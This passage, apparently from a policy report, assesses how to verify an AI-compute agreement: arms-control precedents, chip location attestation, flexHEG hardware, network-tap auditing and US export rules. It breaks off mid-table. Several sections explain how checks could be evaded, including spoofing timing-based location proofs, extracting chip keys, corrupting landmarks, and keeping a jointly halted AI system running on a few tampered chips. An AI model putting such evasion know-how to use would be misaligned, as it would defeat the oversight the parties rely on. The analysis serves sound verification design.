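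The inspectors could bring measuring tapes, torches, compasses, pocket calculators, seals and radiation detectors, but could not use their own electronic devices on site. The host chose where they stood to read each missile's number. If they wanted a photograph of something suspicious, the host supplied the camera and one of its escorts took the picture. These rules let the inspectors count while protecting the host's secrets.

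Inspectors at a missile base can tell types of missile apart by measuring their length and diameter. Measuring servers in a data centre would be almost useless, because servers that look alike can contain different generations of AI chip. Inspectors could count the servers by eye, but they would need to open or test some of them to learn how much computing capacity they had found.

The two missile treaties also counted warheads differently, and A, B and C would face a similar choice. Under START, every missile of a given type counted as carrying a fixed number of warheads, even if some carried fewer. Under New START, inspectors checked the number actually on a missile. The difference was large. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, START's last data exchange, in July 2009, listed over 5,900 deployed American warheads, when the Pentagon put the number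 below 2,200.

The START method would be convenient for chips, because inspectors could count every rack as full without opening it. But it would be unsafe for a cap on each party's share of the chips. If B and C had many half-empty racks, counting them as full would make A's share look smaller than it was. START limited each side to a fixed number of warheads, so overcounting one side's warheads did not allow the other side to have more. A, B and C could likewise limit A to 120,000 chips instead of 40 per cent, though they would have to renegotiate the number whenever the system grew.

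New START inspectors also didn't have to work out which government operated each weapon. Neither side could base its long-range weapons outside its own territory, so each government owned, operated and housed everything that counted against its limit. But if AI chips are rented, inspectors could count them and still not know whose share they belong to.

### Satellites, and sites that nobody declared

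New START's inspections covered declared facilities, and inspectors could look for undeclared weapons there. To find weapons hidden elsewhere, each side depended mainly on national technical means, above all satellites. Both sides promised not to blind, jam or destroy the other's satellites, and not to hide weapons in ways that would impede verification by satellite, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.

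Satellites and inspections supported each other. Each side gave 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory, so the other could point a satellite at the gate. Inspectors might later find the missile at its base and check its number. If satellite images showed a missile leaving without notice, or inspectors found an unlisted number, the host would need to explain why.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses that ban interfering with national technical means and seven that ban concealment, all in bilateral treaties. A similar clause for AI might forbid A from burying a large data centre, disguising its cooling equipment or hiding its power lines.

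Satellites would still reveal less about chips than about missiles. They cannot count the chips inside a data centre, and chips in storage draw no power that could reveal their location. New START limited deployed weapons and also limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers in total, in service or not, so that neither could build up a large reserve and suddenly deploy it. A, B and C would need to count spare chips for the same reason, but undeclared chips would be much harder to find than undeclared launchers or bombers.

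Critics thought even New START was weak at detecting hidden forces. The Heritage Foundation's *New START*, from a conservative Washington think tank, lists detection of a covert nuclear force among the treaty's main verification challenges. A party benefits most from using its own inspectors and satellites when it is rich enough to have both. If C has no satellites, it will have to rely on what A or B is willing to show it.

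### Inspectors who live at the gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let the United States and the Soviet Union station resident inspectors at each other's factory gates. For thirteen years, American inspectors at Votkinsk checked departing trucks for banned SS-20 missiles. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch at a Hercules plant in Utah, so each side accepted the same kind of inspection it asked of the other.

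Resident inspectors would solve the problem of the lorry at the back door. In a joint shutdown, an official from B inside A's data centre could tell B within minutes that the machines had stopped. Having an official from C there would also help. The 200 or so inspectors needed for round-the-clock cover at 20 sites could work in pairs, with one official from each visiting party. If each visiting party insisted on having two of its own people on duty, about 400 inspectors would be needed.

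Inspections at factory gates are harder to arrange for chips than for missiles. The missile factory at Votkinsk was in the Soviet Union, which had signed the treaty, but an agreement between only the United States and China could not place inspectors at a chip factory in Taiwan.

Governments may also lose interest in keeping resident inspectors. START provided for continuous monitoring of mobile missile production, but New START dropped it after the two presidents asked for a simpler and cheaper system. The Heritage Foundation counted the loss of checks on mobile missiles among the most significant changes. A, B and C might similarly cut resident inspectors to save money in a quiet year, then badly need them when someone ordered a halt.

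### What outsiders learn

If A and B inspect each other and C does not take part, C learns very little. New START let each side publish overall totals, but site diagrams, missile numbers and geographic coordinates stayed confidential unless both agreed to release them. On these terms, C would see that A declared 120,000 chips and B declared 90,000, but could not check either number. A and B might also discover that both had broken the rules and agree to keep quiet.

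C can protect itself by inspecting A and B directly, which is manageable among three parties but much harder among ten. Direct inspection among members also doesn't help countries outside the agreement that worry about what its members are doing.

Brazil and Argentina chose a middle course between mutual inspection and an international inspectorate. Both regarded the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminating against countries without nuclear weapons, according to *ABACC, un ejemplo de integración y transparencia* (Oliveira and Do Canto, 2014). NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear security, records that they set up a joint agency, ABACC, in July 1991 to make sure that both used nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. The agency sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones.

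The two countries and ABACC then signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency in December 1991, and it took effect in March 1994, according to Vicens, of Argentina's nuclear regulator. This gave other governments an outside check, so they did not have to rely on the two neighbours vouching for each other. A, B and C could do the same by inspecting one another through a small joint office and letting an international body check its work.

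Brazil and Argentina are weaker evidence about real adversaries. ABACC dates the strengthening of their nuclear relations to the 1980s, and their presidents met at Puerto Iguazú in 1985, six years before the agency was created. Inspection probably helped preserve trust between the two governments, but they had already built much of it.

### How New START's inspections ended

The COVID-19 pandemic stopped New START's inspections, and the war in Ukraine then helped keep them from restarting. Washington and Moscow agreed to suspend visits, and none took place after 1 April 2020. They extended the treaty for five years in 2021. According to an NTI fact sheet, the United States tried to restart inspections in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine.

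Russia also complained that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of the United States. The State Department replied that the inspectors had everything they needed, including visas, approved aircraft and clear flight routes, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. An international inspectorate might have helped settle this dispute, since its staff could have reported which side was blocking the visits.

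NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* reports that the United States responded in kind, withholding its own treaty data and blocking Russian inspections. But Russia did not resume inspections. Reciprocity works only while each side values what it learns from the other more than what it gains by refusing inspection, and by 2023 Russia apparently no longer did. MIRI's draft agreement would require powering off any AI chips that inspectors could not check, which would be a heavier penalty than losing access to a rival's sites.

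The Federation of American Scientists judged in 2021 that notifications and national technical means had still provided adequate verification during the first year without visits. Russia later suspended its participation in the treaty, which ended the notifications too, but said it would keep to the limits. US officials reported that Russia stayed below them until the treaty expired, according to *After New START* (2026). But the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. If inspectors had still been counting warheads, they could have reduced that uncertainty.

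New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the main limits for another year, without verification, but President Trump asked instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). His officials objected mainly to the absence of China, whose arsenal had grown from 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said an arrangement that ignored this growth would leave the United States and its allies less safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

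China has refused to join such a treaty, and by 20 October 2026 nothing had replaced New START, according to a Vietnamese news report (An Ninh Thủ Đô, *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí*, 2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026).

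## The case for verification by chips and jointly trusted equipment

Russia ended New START's inspections by refusing to let the inspectors return. Supporters of hardware verification would assign much of the checking to devices inside the AI chips or installed beside them. These devices run continuously and don't depend on a country admitting inspectors for each check. A could still unplug them, but B and C would notice within minutes that the devices had stopped reporting, instead of finding out at the next visit.

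At the IAEA's average rate, inspectors would enter each site about twice a year, while a chip could confirm its location every hour. A device can also reveal less than a visit. An inspector walking through a hall sees its layout, wiring and cooling, but a device can reduce everything it records to one agreed statement, such as confirmation that a particular chip is in B.

Devices would also let the parties verify compliance without trusting the host or agreeing on an inspector. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) accept that a third party that inspects everyone and reports only whether they comply would be ideal. But they think it would be extremely difficult to find or create one that all the major powers trust, so they want the hardware itself to do the checking.

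### How a chip proves where it is

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends locating chips by timing signals rather than by GPS. GPS could in principle locate a chip to within 100 metres or better, but its signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out, and researchers have faked them with equipment costing about $200. The timing method relies on a secret cryptographic key unique to each chip, and on landmarks, which are servers in known places.

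1. A landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from a holder of that chip's key.
4. The landmark halves the round-trip time and multiplies it by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

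Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply takes 3 ms, the signal spent at most 1.5 ms travelling each way, so the chip is within 300 km of the landmark. Each extra landmark adds another circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

In an example from IAPS, a signal from a chip in Tokyo takes 4.665 ms to reach a landmark in Osaka, so the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka and cannot be in China. If the buyer had resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the signal would take 24.24 ms, and the chip could be anywhere within 4,848 km. The owner could then no longer show that the chip was in Japan, and investigators would have a reason to look for it, although the delay would not prove that it was in China.

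A host can slow a chip's replies, but this only enlarges the circle within which the chip could be. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that a quick reply proves a chip is near, but a slow reply does not prove it is far away. The parties should therefore require the host to prove that each chip registered in B is there, by having the chip answer a landmark in B within a set time. Any chip that answered late would count as unverified. Systems that estimate a chip's most likely position from the pattern of delays are easier to fool. IAPS cites research in which added delays moved a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection.

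A faster path is more dangerous than a slower one. Suppose a company from A owns chips registered in B and secretly ships one home, 400 km from B's landmark. A round trip through fibre takes at least 4 ms, so a 3 ms limit would detect the move. But radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so the reply could arrive in 2.7 ms over a straight radio link, and the chip would wrongly appear to be within 270 km of the landmark.

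The parties can close this gap by assuming that every signal travels at 300 km per millisecond, so that a 3 ms reply places the chip within 450 km instead of 300. In the Osaka example, the circle around the landmark would grow from 933 km to about 1,400 km, just large enough to include Shanghai. Many chips that are where their owners say they are would also fail the test, because real internet traffic is much slower than light. After some trials with real landmark times, IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of cases.

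Private fibre lines, known as dark fibre, cause a similar problem. Internet traffic takes detours, so some systems assume that a signal covers less than 200 km in a millisecond, but a signal on a host's direct line can travel faster than they assume. IAPS estimates that a line between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km apart, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. But signals in dark fibre cannot exceed the full 200 km per millisecond, so the parties would avoid this problem by using that limit or the higher one for radio.

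A, B and C could avoid most of these problems by putting landmarks inside the 20 declared sites, where an honest chip would answer almost immediately. The time a chip needs to sign would remain a problem, because every tenth of a millisecond adds 10 km to the bound, or 15 km if the bound assumes signals travel at the speed of radio.

Each party would also need its own landmark at every site, because A could falsify the reports from any landmark it controls. In one study that IAPS cites, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift a device's estimated location by about 700 km. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a protocol that tolerates a large fraction of dishonest participants. With only three parties, it would be simpler for C to rely only on its own landmarks, though guards would have to protect those in A's territory from A.

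None of this helps if someone extracts a chip's key. The landmark measures its distance to whatever signs the random number, which need not be the chip. The company from A could copy the key to a cheap computer near the landmark in B. The landmark would then receive prompt, correctly signed replies while the chip worked in A. To raise A's share of the total from 40 to 41 per cent this way, the company would have to move 3,000 chips and extract the key from each.

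In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by a hardware fingerprint instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised up to 100 per cent of the chips it had already fingerprinted, but only in small-scale tests. The method may work less well on 300,000 chips, many of them the same model.

### Field tests, Nvidia and the Chip Security Act

Developers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, published in September 2025. Transformer gives no error figure, and the available figures come from tests on ordinary internet computers. An unsigned implementation note, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites research that located machines in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, with similar results in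 the United States using 450. IAPS cites a median error below 10 km where landmarks were plentiful. An error of 100 km would be acceptable in the middle of a large country but not near a border.

The method is cheap. IAPS estimates that a few dozen landmarks would be enough to check that exported chips are not in forbidden countries, and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The 248 inspectors in the earlier estimate would cost at least $20 million a year.

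Estimates of how soon it could be ready vary. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated two to four years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a September 2026 report by Avellar and a co-author for IAPS, includes it among methods that could be in use in about one year. Nvidia's H100 already has a security module that could probably run the protocol after an update to its firmware, the chip's built-in software. The report still described such an update as something chipmakers could do, not something they had done.

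Congress may soon require location verification for chips. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026. By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final version, which Congress had not yet passed, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

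Accounts of what the bill requires differ. *Near-Term Verification Methods* quotes a clause requiring "mechanisms that implement location verification", using techniques feasible when the law takes effect. A House committee's summary in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* also lists location verification among the main provisions. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the committee chose a lighter version, which does not require companies to install location tracking and accepts some of their existing security practices. The bill may require companies to verify locations but let them choose how, in which case much would depend on the Commerce Department's rules.

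Nvidia says it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. In *The Chip Security Act*, CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill of that name, replies that the bill's text forbids interpreting it as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.

Even a strict version would be only a partial model for a location cap. The bill covers chips that leave the United States, so Washington could locate American chips abroad, but other countries would learn nothing about the chips in America. A cap needs the same check on every party, especially the one with the most chips.

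Location attestation also works only while a chip is switched on and connected. Avellar notes that it gives little information during shipping and storage. A joint shutdown would therefore disable the location check too, and A could move its chips during the halt without any landmark detecting it, so someone would have to watch the doors of the buildings that hold them.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

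A chip's location does not show what the chip is doing. Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which could check both. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold each AI chip, its memory and a second chip called a guarantee processor. All data going in or out would pass through this processor, which could inspect, encrypt and sign it.

If anyone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a circuit that wiped the secrets inside, including the signing key. Without that key, the owner could no longer use the chip to prove anything. The designers could also make the circuit blow microscopic fuses, permanently disabling the AI chip.

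The guarantee processor could confirm facts about the chip's work without revealing the details. Thousands of these processors could combine their records to show, for example, that a developer had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without disclosing the actual amount. They could also enforce rules, which the chip's owner, a government, or a quorum of states could have the power to set and change. To keep the rules current, each processor could require a firmware update about every three months and stop the chip if none arrived.

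FlexHEGs could also control copies of the weights, which nobody can do by counting chips. The guarantee processors could encrypt a model before it left a device, so that only certain other flexHEG devices could decrypt it. In the A-B-C agreement, A could then copy the encrypted file to its undeclared hall, but could not decrypt it there to run the joint system on the hall's 60,000 chips. This would work only if the weights had never existed unencrypted outside such devices.

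If flexHEGs worked that well, the location of the chips would matter much less, because a government that seized them would still need the other parties' approval to change what they ran. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that strong flexHEGs would make location checks unnecessary, although adding such checks to a finished flexHEG would probably take less than a year.

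Nobody has yet built a flexHEG that could withstand a determined state. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. Routing all of a chip's traffic through a second processor might also slow the chip by an unknown amount. The design does not cover chips already in use unless someone can enclose them afterwards.

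### Equipment for the chips that already exist

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, looks for schemes that could work without such speculative advances. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models across many small data centres, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work. It still concludes that a few years of serious effort could make rules about computing in data centres verifiable.

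In one of their schemes, the parties would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in each data centre and build a separate data centre that both sides had verified. If C wanted to check that A's chips were running only the approved model, the installed hardware could record evidence of the chips' work. A would send this evidence to the mutually verified data centre, where an agreed program would test it and release only the result, so C would learn whether A had complied without seeing A's data.

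Experts have less to check in a narrow-purpose device. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and can run almost any program, while a recorder needs to do only one job. Shared data centres have to be more versatile, but the parties need only a few of them and can choose the sites and equip them together.

Harack and colleagues rate some kinds of agreement as verifiable today, including those in which states pool resources for a common goal. They rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Detecting and responding to an AI emergency, probably the item on their list closest to a joint shutdown, gets only a "maybe" even after those five years.

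Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft published for criticism, describes a system that engineers could add to existing data centres in weeks or months. It assumes the worst case, in which the host government and its companies work together to cheat, and the verifying government and its companies work together to steal the host's secrets.

Cankaya would place network taps, simple devices that copy passing data, on the cables between A's servers. The taps would compute a hash of the traffic, a short string of digits that changes if the data change, and send only signed hashes to C. A would keep the data. C could later choose some hashes at random and require A to produce the data behind them. If A had altered the data, their hash would not match the one C received.

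A would enter the chosen data into computers with no outside connection. The computers would repeat the work, check it against the agreed rules and release a result in a fixed format. Several machines from different makers would run the same check, so that a fault or a backdoor in one would show up as a difference between their results.

The only parts that both sides must trust are analogue components simple enough for inspectors to examine, so the design needs no jointly trusted computer chip. One example is an optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre so that both sides receive the same signal. If the verifier's equipment sent stolen secrets out through such a fibre, the host would receive a copy too.

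Random checks work well against a party that wants to cheat without being caught, because it has to evade every check. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If it sampled one million at random, and one in 300,000 broke the rules, it would have about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one violation on the first day. But picking a violation helps only if the software recognises it. A mismatch might also come from a cosmic ray or a bug, so the parties would need an agreed way to tell accidents from cheating.

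Cankaya would like the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1 per cent. For the 300,000 chips in the joint system, that means under $940 million, and preferably under $94 million.

### Which mechanisms are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring chips, verifying claims about them and enforcing rules on them. Some mechanisms have versions at different stages, so they appear at more than one level. This table gives examples.

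| Ansari's rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' usage records, power monitoring, trade-data analysis, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near term, needing engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, chip registries, attestation using current commercial security features |
| Needs research and development | Meters that count a chip's computations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, flexHEGs, built-in off-switches |
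| Speculative | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval, built-in limits on connections between chips |

Physical inspection by people is the only verification method that Ansari considers deployable now. The other methods in the top row mostly monitor cooperative companies or restrict sales. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty between many states would need most are also the least mature.

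Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work had begun when he published in April 2026, the mechanisms would be in place between late 2031 and 2034. In his pessimistic scenario, the leverage that comes from concentrated chip manufacturing erodes by about 2032, after which governments would find it harder to require the mechanisms in every new chip. In his optimistic scenario, that leverage lasts until about 2036.

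These dates apply to features built into new chips. Ansari's list does not include network taps like Cankaya's, which could arrive sooner because they are separate from the chips. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, not the results of engineering tests, and secret projects may be further ahead.

Ansari also expects companies to look mostly for flaws in software, whereas a state can open a chip in a specialised laboratory and edit its circuits. Doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. He therefore argues that chips do not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find, like a broken seal at a nuclear plant.

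This is reassuring for a location cap, which A can breach significantly only by tampering with thousands of chips. It is much less reassuring for a joint shutdown, because a state laboratory would need to defeat the protection on only about 16 chips to keep a slow copy of the system running.

Ansari's *Beyond Training* rates another 20 mechanisms, this time for models in use. Fifteen are already based on commercial technology. But none is adequate when the party running the model is a highly capable state, and all three parties to the A-B-C agreement may be such states.

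### Who certifies the devices

Somebody still has to verify that the devices do what they should. If an international body certifies them, the parties again have to trust its staff, and a flaw that the staff miss could affect every device of the same design. Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat by inserting a backdoor during design, manufacture or packaging than by attacking individual chips.

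Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole flexHEG design so that every party's engineers can search it for flaws. They also propose monitoring the supply chain to every party's satisfaction, because the factory might not follow the published design. The parties could test finished chips by cutting some open. If 1 per cent of A's chips contained altered circuits, examining 300 chosen at random would give C a 95 per cent chance of finding one. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so destroying 300 would cost a little over $9 million. But this works only if examiners can recognise the alteration, and Cankaya considers proving that an advanced chip contains no backdoor an unsolved problem.

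Cankaya proposes that each party certify only its own equipment. C would trust the computers C had built, A would trust A's, and both sets would process the same data. If the results differed, the parties would know that something was wrong. B could add a third set, which would help show whose equipment was at fault unless B was colluding with one of the others.

This largely removes the need for a common certifier, but people would still have to guard the equipment. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to protect unguarded hardware against a highly capable state, so his design requires random inspections and continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the cables and everyone who enters. The parties might still want many of the 200 resident inspectors in the earlier estimate, but their work would be simpler and less intrusive because they would check seals, cables and doors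 without needing to know what the chips were computing. A could still expel the inspectors, and B and C could then no longer rely on readings from any equipment left behind.

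## The case for national regulators and independent auditors

Supporters of national regulation would start with the bodies that already have legal power over operators, and have independent auditors do much of the detailed work. If the company that runs A's data centres refuses to let A's regulator in, the regulator can return with the police, demand the records, and fine the company or withdraw its licence. An international inspectorate has none of these powers, and B and C have none of them inside A.

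National regulators can also start sooner than an international agency. The IAEA had no model agreement on inspections for 13 years. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department gave companies four months to prepare for worldwide limits on where they put AI chips. In June 2026, one order from the same department led Anthropic to withdraw two models everywhere. A, B and C could each pass a law that makes the 40 per cent cap a condition of running the joint system, and leave the treaty for later.

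### The American limits of January 2025

The closest legal precedent for a location cap is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for 18 allied destinations, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and for companies that passed a vetting process.

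A company from the United States or one of the 18 could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world, though not in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. In return, it had to accept limits on where it put its computing power:

- no more than 25 per cent outside the United States and the 18 allied destinations
- no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group
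- for companies based in the United States, no more than 50 per cent abroad.

An American company with a million identical chips would therefore have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in countries outside the allied group, but no more than 70,000 in any one of those countries, so it would have needed at least four of them to use the whole allowance.

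BIS set the limits in units of processing performance, so a company could not evade them by installing fewer but faster chips. It counted all the chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. Rented chips therefore counted towards their owner's share in the country where they were located. If a different company operated the chips, both the owner and the operator needed authorisation.

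Companies from outside the allied group could apply for a similar status, but each had a fixed allowance per country instead of a share. The allowance rose every quarter, and BIS set it about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Under ordinary licences, each country outside the group could receive a total of 790 million units through 2027. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) equated the rule's 26.9-million-unit limit for small orders with roughly 1,700 advanced chips, so 790 million units is about 50,000 chips.

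Small orders needed no licence and did not count against a country's total. Each buyer could receive about 1,700 chips a year this way, so 36 buyers in one country could have imported 60,000, as many as in A's hidden hall. BIS would have had certificates from all 36, but detecting the scheme would have required somebody to notice that the buyers were working together.

The rule also covered weights, which is unusual. Companies with the authorisation could store the weights of the most advanced unpublished models only in allied countries, or elsewhere in secure facilities that allied companies owned or operated. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, which listed the conditions, also required them to limit how fast data could leave. Any connection that could leak a whole model within six months had to be narrow and closely reviewed. For a two-terabyte model,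 that means any connection carrying more than about 11 gigabytes a day. This limit slows down an outside thief but doesn't prevent an owner from deliberately copying the weights.

### How BIS would have checked

Companies would have had to declare their own chips to BIS every 1 February and 1 August, listing them by facility and including those they had bought, moved, installed, lost or resold. The requirements were loosely drafted. One item appears to leave out sites in the countries where the 7 per cent limit applied, although another asks for totals that include them.

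Between reports, a company had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under the authorisation, and 180 days' notice before sending any to a new data centre. It had to keep its records for five years and let BIS audit the records and the buildings. A company that broke the conditions could lose its authorisation in one country or worldwide, and BIS could refuse it further chips.

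Private auditors had a smaller role. Once a year, a government-accredited firm had to certify that each data centre met federal security standards. Only firms that had already certified a cloud provider at the highest civilian security level could do this work. Their certification did not cover the number of chips, so if BIS had wanted to know whether a hall in Brazil held 20,000 chips or 35,000, it would have had to send its own staff or believe the company.

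### Why the limits never took effect

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the requirements would have "stifled American innovation". ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported that Nvidia and AMD had argued the limits would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. Many lower-tier countries also objected. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the allied list, and the European Commission welcomed the rescission.

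In these complaints, governments and companies objected to the limits themselves and to Washington setting them alone, not to verification. B and C might accept a 40 per cent cap that they had helped write and that applied equally to A.

The limits remained in the federal code for the next 18 months, but BIS did not enforce them. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The announcement could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress, according to another firm, Holland & Knight (2026). BIS removed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026.

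The administration drafted a replacement that would have required foreign buyers to admit American inspectors as a condition of their export licences, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the department had already promised not to return to the Biden framework when it withdrew the draft in March 2026.

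The rule that replaced the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 drops the caps on companies' shares. It requires licences, with some exceptions, for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, and restricts who may use chips remotely. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The supplier must find out how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre will not say, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. A, B and C could usefully copy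 this presumption, because it makes an operator's silence count against the operator.

A January 2026 US rule in the Federal Register lets exporters send certain chips to China and Macau only up to half the volume of the same product that they ship to US customers. The rule limits sales, which a regulator can check from invoices, but it does not show where the chips go afterwards.

### The same rules in A, B and C

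Suppose a single company runs the joint system, and A, B and C each license it on the condition that no jurisdiction hosts more than 40 per cent of the chips. The company would send the same list of 300,000 chips to all three regulators. Each regulator would count the chips within its own borders and send the result to the other two. If the company gave different totals to different governments, the regulators would find out as soon as they compared lists.

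This arrangement works best against a company that cheats without its government's knowledge. If the company hid 60,000 chips in A, A's regulator could demand its invoices and electricity bills, question its staff and search the building. A's government would have good reason to do so, since the company would be deceiving A as well as A's partners.

If A's government ordered the hall built, the same powers would protect it, because officials who can compel a company to produce records can also declare those records secret. B's regulator could fine the company's branch in B, but A could have its army run the hall without the company.

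National rules can also conflict with the joint cap. If A kept the old American rule that a company must have at least half its computing power at home, the operator would need to keep 150,000 of its 300,000 chips in A, while the joint cap allowed only 120,000. It could satisfy both rules by owning another 60,000 chips in A outside the joint system, which would bring its total there to 180,000 of 360,000. These are the same totals as in the case of the hidden hall, but here the extra chips would be legal and declared.

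The American rule of November 2026 would cause a different conflict if A were the United States and C were China. If B's 90,000 chips were American H100s, a company from C could use only about 750 of them without a licence from Washington. A could cut off C's use of the system by refusing the licence, whatever the three had agreed about quorums. But a court might limit this power. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that Congress has given BIS authority for every part of the rule, since BIS had asked for a new law to cover remote access.

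### What auditors may examine now

The laws and pledges on auditing mostly concern whether an AI model is dangerous and whether its developer takes precautions. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits become compulsory only a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

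Under SB 315, each developer must publish a safety framework, and an auditor must test whether the developer follows it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks and how the developer reduces them, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the company's own use of its models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It does not have to cover the location of chips or joint shutdown. But the operator of the joint system could add the 40 per cent cap and the halt procedure to its framework, and an auditor could then check whether it follows them.

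California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also make developers publish safety plans. Shortly before the Illinois governor signed SB 315, the law firm Akerman found that neither state yet had a clear way to verify that developers followed their plans.

The European Commission has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the source code. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the documents, the developer must report how much computation it used in training, but need not report where the chips are.

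Voluntary commitments are vaguer. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for internal controls and an outside auditor, but nobody can enforce it in court. In the same month, Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators could probably learn a good deal about where the companies' models run, but the proposal was part of a call to slow AI development, not a plan to account for hardware.

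| Arrangement | Does it cover where components are? | Does it cover shutdown? |
|---|---|---|
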